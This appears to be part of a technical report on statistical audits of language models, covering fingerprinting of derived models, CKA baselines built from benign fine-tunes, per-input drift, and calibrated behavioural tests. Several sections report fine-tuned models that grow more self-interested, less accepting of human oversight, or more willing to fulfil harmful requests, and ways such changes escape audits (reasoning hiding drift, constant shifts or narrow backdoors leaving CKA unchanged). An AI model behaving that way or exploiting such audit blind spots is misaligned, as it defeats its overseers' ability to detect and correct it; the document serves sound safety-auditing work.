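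Ten fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7b would count as little more than one unrelated model, since they have nearly the same activity. This can make benchmarks look much larger than they are. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a version of LeafBench with 149 models, all built from seven base models. The version that *SELF* used has 65 models from seven lineages. Establishing a false-positive rate of 1% would take 299 independent pairs, which seven lineages can't provide, so REEF's detection rate of 63% at that level is much less certain than the size of the benchmark suggests.

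Resampling should follow the same logic. Zeng and colleagues resample suspect models, keeping each model's scores together, and check the results by resampling whole model families. They treat that check as secondary because they had only six families. Wu and colleagues shuffle the family labels of their 32 models instead of shuffling pairs. They set no threshold for individual pairs because the scores for different relationships overlap.

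When choosing unrelated models, an auditor should take at most one from each lineage, match the suspect's size and generation, and include models that were probably trained on similar data. A sample of old or very different models would make the threshold too low. If a suspect scores 0.75 and comparable unrelated models reach 0.80, the score is not evidence of copying, even if its standard error is 0.001.

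### Comparing how activity changes between layers

Tang and colleagues propose a method called TrFP, which compares how activity changes from layer to layer. For each prompt, it records three numbers at every layer:

1. The size of the layer's change to the activity, relative to the activity it received.
2. The difference between this relative size and that of the previous layer.
3. The total distance the activity has moved since the first layer.

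TrFP subtracts from each number its average over the prompts, then rescales the result. It takes the cosine between the two models' sets of three numbers at matching depths and averages the cosines over prompts and depths. The numbers depend only on lengths, so the auditor doesn't have to match units between the models. The method needs access to the activity at every layer.

In the test with 14 reference models and 56 candidates, related pairs scored 0.887 on average and unrelated pairs 0.248. A threshold of 0.5 classified all 770 pairs correctly. Scores fluctuated with 10–20 prompts, but with 100–200 they were close to their values at 1,000. Changing the prompt dataset altered the scores, but the one related model tested scored well above the six unrelated ones on all five datasets.

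This is much better separation than REEF achieved on the same models, but the candidates came from only seven families, so each reference model had only six unrelated families to compare with. Counting each family once, finding no false positives for one reference model is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 39%. The bound would be 0.4% if the 672 unrelated pairs were independent, but they are not. Even the families are not fully independent, since three of the seven are Qwen models. TrFP needs to be tested on many more lineages, preferably by other researchers.

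### A test that doesn't need a sample of unrelated models

When two models have the same architecture, an auditor can avoid the problem of choosing reference models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the correspondence between individual units, which CKA ignores. The units inside a layer's feed-forward block start with random weights and in arbitrary order, so unit 7 in one model has no special connection to unit 7 in a model that started independently. A fine-tuned model's units normally still correspond to those of the model it came from.

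The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using their activity or their weights, then checks whether paired units tend to occupy the same positions. If the models are independent, every ordering of the matched units is equally likely, so the test gives an exact p-value without a sample of unrelated models. It tests whether the two models started from the same weights, unlike shuffling prompts, which tests whether they respond to inputs in related ways.

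Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, the case in which a similarity score is most likely to be misleading. At four points in training, the activity-based p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, so the test did not flag the two models as related at any of them.

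The exact p-value requires that both models have the same architecture and that their units have kept their order. A more general version of the test compares two different matchings of the units, and can identify which layers of a large model a developer used to build a smaller one. This version hasn't been proven exact, but its results for 141 unrelated model pairs were close to what a valid p-value would give.

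For a suspected fine-tune of an open model, the exact test is better than a CKA threshold, but it detects only inherited weights. If a developer trained a new model from random weights to imitate the reference model's outputs, the test would classify the two as independent.

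## Testing whether a new version has changed internally

An auditor comparing two versions of a language model has advantages that a neuroscientist rarely has. The auditor can read every unit, usually match it to its counterpart in the other version, and take measurements with almost no noise.

Two versions almost always score far above chance. With 200 prompts, the debiased CKA of shuffled data has a standard deviation of about 0.007, so a score of 0.99 is about 140 standard deviations above chance, and even a score of 0.5 is about 70 above. The shuffle test therefore can't distinguish a version that hardly changed from one that changed a great deal. It is more useful to compare the score with the scores that harmless changes produce.

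### Building a baseline from harmless changes

An auditor can make harmless variants of a model in three ways. Rerunning the unchanged model with its prompts batched differently measures rounding noise. Quantising the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) produces a slightly larger disturbance that many developers accept in normal use. Repeating a fine-tuning run with new random seeds measures how much the result depends on chance in training, such as the order of the examples.

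Training noise can be much larger than the error from choosing prompts. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice and measured how far their activity moved along directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. He expressed each movement as a percentage of the full shift, the difference between a model trained only on harmful advice and one trained only on correct advice. For some traits, two runs on the same data with different seeds differed by as much as a fifth of the full shift, while resampling the 115 test prompts moved the readings by only 1–3%.

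A 20% difference between two runs suggests a standard deviation of about 14% for a single run. Adding a 3% error from the choice of prompts brings the total to 14.5%, and using four times as many prompts would only reduce it to 14.2%. These figures come from three pairs of runs and from readings along chosen directions, so the relative sizes of the two errors could differ for CKA. But an error bar that covers only the choice of prompts can't be relied on to cover training noise.

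Reruns make a poor harmless baseline because almost any fine-tuning would change the model more than a rerun does. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading without making its answers more self-interested, and that shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful advice. The auditor should therefore compare the update with a matched fine-tuning run that leaves out only the part in question.

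Comparing a harmful fine-tune and a benign one separately with the old version can still hide the difference between them. If benign training moves the activity a distance of 2, and the harmful content moves it a further 1 at right angles, the harmful version is √5, or about 2.24, from the old version, only 12% further than the benign one. Comparing the two fine-tunes directly removes the movement they share.

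This leads to the following procedure:

1. Identify the part of the update in question, such as a new set of training examples.
2. Repeat the fine-tuning m + 1 times without that part, keeping the amount of data and the settings the same but changing the seed.
3. Test the behaviour of these variants and leave out any that turn out to be harmful, using a rule set in advance.
4. Pick one variant at random as the reference, and compute debiased CKA between it and each of the other m variants.
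5. Compute the score between the new version and the same reference, using the same prompts, token positions, layers and preprocessing, and compare it with the m scores.

The third step is necessary because benign data can have harmful effects. In Kaplan's experiment, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical advice. An auditor who built the baseline from such variants without testing them would treat that drop as normal.

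If retraining is too expensive, the auditor can use reruns and quantised copies instead. If the new version's score lies within the spread of their scores, then by this measure it has changed no more than they did. A lower score is inconclusive, because ordinary fine-tuning could also have caused it.

### How many harmless variants an audit needs

If the new version is also harmless, each of the m + 1 scores is equally likely to be the lowest. Flagging a version that scores below all m variants therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1/(m + 1) on average, but the true rate could be much higher with an unlucky set of variants. By the same calculation as for unrelated models, being 95% confident that the true rate is below a given level takes about three times as many variants as bringing the average down to that level.

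| False-alarm rate | Variants needed on average | Variants needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

Nineteen variants plus the reference run may be affordable for a small fine-tuning job but not for the full training of a large model. Cheap reruns can't replace the missing fine-tunes, because 15 reruns and four fine-tunes provide only four examples of how much fine-tuning varies.

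With fewer variants, the auditor has to assume a shape for the distribution. Since CKA can't exceed 1, it is more reasonable to assume a bell curve for ln(1 − CKA) than for CKA itself. The auditor calculates the mean and standard deviation of this quantity over the m variants, and flags the new version if its value exceeds

mean + k × standard deviation, where k = t × √(1 + 1/m)

Here t is the cut-off from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. It allows for the error in estimating the standard deviation from so few runs.

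| Variants m | k for a 5% false-alarm rate | k for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Suppose five benign variants score 0.990, 0.988, 0.991, 0.989 and 0.987. The formula flags a new version that scores below 0.985 at the 5% level, or below 0.980 at the 1% level. Using the lowest of the five scores as the threshold would require no assumption about how scores are distributed, but it would falsely flag one harmless update in six.

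The spread among variants also determines when more prompts stop helping. These five scores have a standard deviation of about 0.0016. In the earlier example of an update that adds one direction of activity, a score of 0.99 had a standard error of 0.002 with 200 prompts. Using 3,200 prompts would lower the standard error to 0.0005, and most of the uncertainty would then come from training. Some of the prompt error also cancels because every comparison uses the same prompts.

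An auditor who tests many layers needs to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. At each layer, they can standardise the m + 1 scores (the m variants' and the new version's) by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They then find the lowest standardised score across the layers for each variant and for the new version, and flag the new version if its score is the lowest of all. The calculation treats the new version and the variants alike, so the false-alarm rate is still 1/(m + 1).

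### High scores after extensive fine-tuning

A similarity score near 1 doesn't prove that a model is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested REEF on six models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7b with very different amounts of data. They also computed a similarity score from the weights of the last two layers.

| Fine-tuned model | Training tokens | CKA at layer 18 | Weight-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7b | 5 million | 0.9950 | 0.995 |
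| Vicuna-1.5-7b | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.995 |
| Wizardmath-7b | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-llama-2-7b | 13 billion | 0.9974 | 0.500 |
| Code-llama-7b | 500 billion | 0.9947 | 0.255 |
| Llemma-7b | 700 billion | 0.9962 | 0.226 |

Code Llama received 100,000 times as much fine-tuning data as the finance model, but their CKA scores differ by only 0.0003. Llemma, a model specialised in mathematics, scored higher than the finance model despite receiving 140,000 times as much data. The weight-based score fell sharply for the three most heavily trained models. CKA's stability helps with tracing copies, but an auditor looking for change needs a score that responds to it.

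The prompts may explain part of this stability, because TruthfulQA's questions give a coding model little chance to use what it has learned. A few directions with very large activity could also dominate the score, as in the earlier example where one unchanged unit kept CKA at 0.9997. The choice of layer explains less, because the average over all pairs of corresponding layers was still 0.993 in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison of derived models.

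CKA can fall much further in other models. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four models with 0.4–57 million parameters, not counting embeddings, then fine-tuned every weight on questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. CKA with the pretrained version dropped to 0.25–0.49 in the deeper layers, while the early layers remained stable. The models were tiny by current standards, so these values may not hold for a large one. But together with the REEF results, they rule out a universal threshold such as 0.95.

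### Large changes and important changes

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, also found the largest changes near the output. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7b, on six datasets covering sentiment, question answering and translation. CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions was lowest in about the last tenth of the layers, with reported values of roughly 0.7–0.9. They computed the scores on individual tokens but don't state how many, so readers can't tell from the curves how large a difference between layers would be meaningful.

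The researchers then looked for the connections that mattered most to each fine-tuned model's task. They estimated how much the output would change if a connection carried activity from a corrupted input, such as a review with its sentiment words masked. They kept the 400 connections with the largest estimated effects. Replacing the activity on those connections reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random connections.

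The important connections clustered in a few layers, which were generally not the layers that changed most. The auditor therefore can't tell from a drop in CKA how much the change matters. A fall from 1 to 0.98 in a layer that controls refusals could have more effect than a fall to 0.8 elsewhere. To test whether the change in a layer affects behaviour, the auditor can put the old version's activity into the new version at that layer and check whether the old behaviour returns.

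*Convergence Without Understanding* gives another reason not to infer behaviour from similarity. It compared 14 separately released models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and used a simple classifier to find the layer at which each model's activity began to predict whether its answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 for 89 of the 91 pairs. The models represented the questions similarly but diverged as they computed their answers.

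The study also found higher CKA on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), though the pattern was reversed in mathematics. Pairs of models also had higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than where they agreed (0.906). This comparison is unreliable because the number of problems in each group varied between pairs, and plain CKA rises when there are fewer inputs. The hard and easy groups had similar sizes, 201 and 224 problems, but a difference in effective dimension could still explain part of the CKA gap between them.

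Two versions of one model should be much more alike than these models were, but an audit of only early layers could still give a high similarity score to versions that answer differently. The auditor should include late layers and, as the translation study showed, response tokens.

### Comparing each input in matched coordinates

Because units keep their places, the auditor can compare a prompt's activation pattern in the old version directly with its pattern in the new one. A simple measure of per-input drift is

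drift = 1 − average cosine between each prompt's old and new patterns

Unlike CKA, this measure can detect a rotation that affects all patterns equally. It also detects a constant shift, in which the update adds the same vector to every pattern. CKA misses such a shift because centring removes it beforehand. The table shows what four simple changes would do in a layer whose patterns average zero before the update.

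| Change to the layer | Debiased CKA | Per-input drift |
|---|---|---|
| Every pattern turns by 60 degrees in the same rotation | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Every pattern gains the same vector, as long as a typical pattern and at right angles to it | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Every pattern doubles in length | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% of prompts get unrelated patterns of the same length | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Neither measure detects the doubling, so the auditor should also report the average length of the patterns. The constant shift is particularly relevant to safety because researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activity. An update that had the same effect would leave CKA at exactly 1 in the layer where it occurred. Kaplan's readings can detect such a shift because they measure average movement along a direction.

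In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured per-input drift between Qwen3-0.6B and a public version trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. Nabi used 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions of similar length, and read the activations at the last prompt token. Drift rose from 0.013 at the first layer to 0.511 at the last, with an average of 0.241. The last-layer drift corresponds to an average cosine of 0.49, or an angle of about 61 degrees between the two models' activations. Nabi did not train the second model, so some of the drift could come from differences other than the reinforcement learning.

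The direction that separated reasoning from factual prompts also changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 across layers, with a low of 0.17. Linear classifiers trained separately on each version could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart, with 99.75% accuracy on the old version and 99.5% on the new one. The task was easy, since a classifier that used only word frequencies was right 96% of the time. An auditor who retrained the classifier for each version would have missed the change, even though the old classifier might not have worked on the new version.

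Nabi did not compute CKA, so the study doesn't show whether CKA would have stayed high. If it had, rotations or constant shifts would account for most of the drift. A low score would mean that relations between prompts had changed too.

Per-input drift is also easier to plan for. It is an ordinary average over prompts, with no chance similarity to subtract, so its standard error is the standard deviation between prompts divided by √n. If the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.1, 400 prompts would give a standard error of 0.005. The auditor can also read the prompts with the largest drift.

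The auditor still needs to compare the measured drift with the drift that harmless changes cause. Reordering a model's units along with the matching weights, for example, would cause large drift without changing any answers. Very large activations cause the opposite problem by hiding real changes. Suppose one unit in a layer of 4,096 has a constant value of 1,000 and the others have typical values around 1. The cosine would stay near 0.996 even if every other unit changed completely. The auditor should therefore also report drift without the units that have the largest activations.

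### Internal changes that accompany a loss of safety

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used CKA to locate a harmful side effect of benign training. They fine-tuned 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20% of 300 harmful requests, up from 10%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25%, up from 13%. Two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model and tests of two other model families did not show the same combination of weaker safety and intact reasoning.

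The CKA distance (1 − CKA) between the old and new versions was measured at each layer on harmful and harmless requests. The harmless requests served as a baseline for the general effect of fine-tuning. The ratio of the harmful-request distance to the harmless-request distance peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of the smaller model. In the larger model, it was 1.25–1.50 in layers 15–19 and below 1 in layers 21–27.

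The ratio of 2.27 is more convincing than those for the larger model. If the researchers used plain CKA, chance similarity would have reduced both distances, but more for the prompt set with the higher effective dimension. With 300 prompts in each set, and effective dimensions of 50 for the harmful set and 150 for the harmless one, equal true distances would give a measured ratio of about 1.29. Debiased CKA would avoid this problem.

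Zhu and colleagues measured, in matched coordinates, how far a model's activity on each harmful prompt moved along a direction that separates refusing from complying. In the larger model, all the layers they had selected moved away from refusal, by 7.08 on average. In the smaller model, individual layers moved a long way in opposite directions, so the average was only −0.013. Both models became less safe, but averaging over layers would have hidden the change in the smaller one.

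In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrowly harmful material makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the change to individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every fine-tuned model. Restoring the original contributions of each model's top five heads reduced misaligned responses more than restoring matched random heads did. Because so few heads can have this effect, CKA over a whole layer could stay high despite a serious change in behaviour.

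The choice of prompts may be less of an obstacle. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate-to-high overlap between the shifts in activity on training prompts and on evaluation prompts after narrow fine-tuning. An auditor who doesn't know what the harmful training data contained might therefore still find traces of it using other prompts.

### A calibrated test of behaviour

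Kaplan's main instrument measures behaviour and is calibrated the way an internal audit needs to be. It tests a model's disposition, or stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or turning down power it doesn't need. The self-interest test has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and another language model classifies the answers. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

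To measure noise, Kaplan asked every model all the questions twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero. Across 40 comparisons on self-interest, the measured differences were typically about 3 percentage points in either direction and averaged 0.6. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40, as expected by chance. He calculated these intervals by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

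He then created changes of known strength. Each fine-tuning set had 6,000 medical questions, a chosen share of which (the dose) had subtly harmful answers, while the rest had correct ones. This kept the amount of training the same at every dose. The table compares Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, at each dose with the same model trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training data | Drift in self-interest, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading, share of full shift |
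|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until at least three-quarters of the training answers were harmful. The internal reading, taken before the model began to reason, rose steadily with the share of harmful answers, as did the drift with reasoning off. When 75% of the answers were harmful, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. Here, an internal measurement revealed a change that the standard behavioural test missed.

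The evidence is limited to two small models and mostly one training run per dose. An auditor also can't show from the internal reading that a change is harmful without comparing it with a benign fine-tune. Testing behaviour with reasoning off gave much the same information and doesn't require access to activations.

### Why one overall score missed the change

Before the main experiment, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven dispositions with 47 questions, comparing the original Qwen with versions trained on correct and on harmful advice. In the version trained on harmful advice, the overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of human oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline.

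Averaging diluted these changes. If the seven dispositions had equal weight and the other five had stayed the same, the overall score would have fallen by about 4.9 points. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the test could reliably detect only overall drops of about 7.6 points or more. Kaplan chose the two dispositions because they had changed most, which tends to exaggerate an effect, so he wrote new questions for the main experiment. In that experiment, the drop in self-interest was about 12 points.

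A single CKA score across all prompts and layers could hide a local change in the same way. Separate scores for each behaviour and layer avoid this, but each needs its own harmless baseline and enough prompts of its own.

### Finding the smallest change an audit can detect

The auditor could also test how sensitive an internal audit is. After setting the threshold from harmless variants, the auditor would fine-tune more copies with increasing shares, or doses, of harmful data, using several seeds per dose. The audit's sensitivity is the lowest dose that it flags reliably. If it flags all 14 runs at one dose, the auditor can be 95% confident that the audit would miss fewer than 20% of such changes. If it flags all of only three runs, the miss rate could be as high as 63% at the same confidence level.

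The result applies only to the kind of change the auditor induced. An audit that detects a 50% dose of bad medical advice might miss a hidden backdoor that affects a few prompts. The induced changes should therefore include the ones the developer is most worried about.

Practitioners following Kaplan's procedure report the smallest drift they could have detected and state every negative result as a limit on how large the change could be. The procedure doesn't set a fixed number of questions. With thirty questions, the smallest detectable drop in self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, but 6.5–11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Detecting a 5-point drop in those last two cases would take 50–140 questions. An internal audit can likewise report its harmless variants, threshold and lowest detected dose along with the number of prompts.
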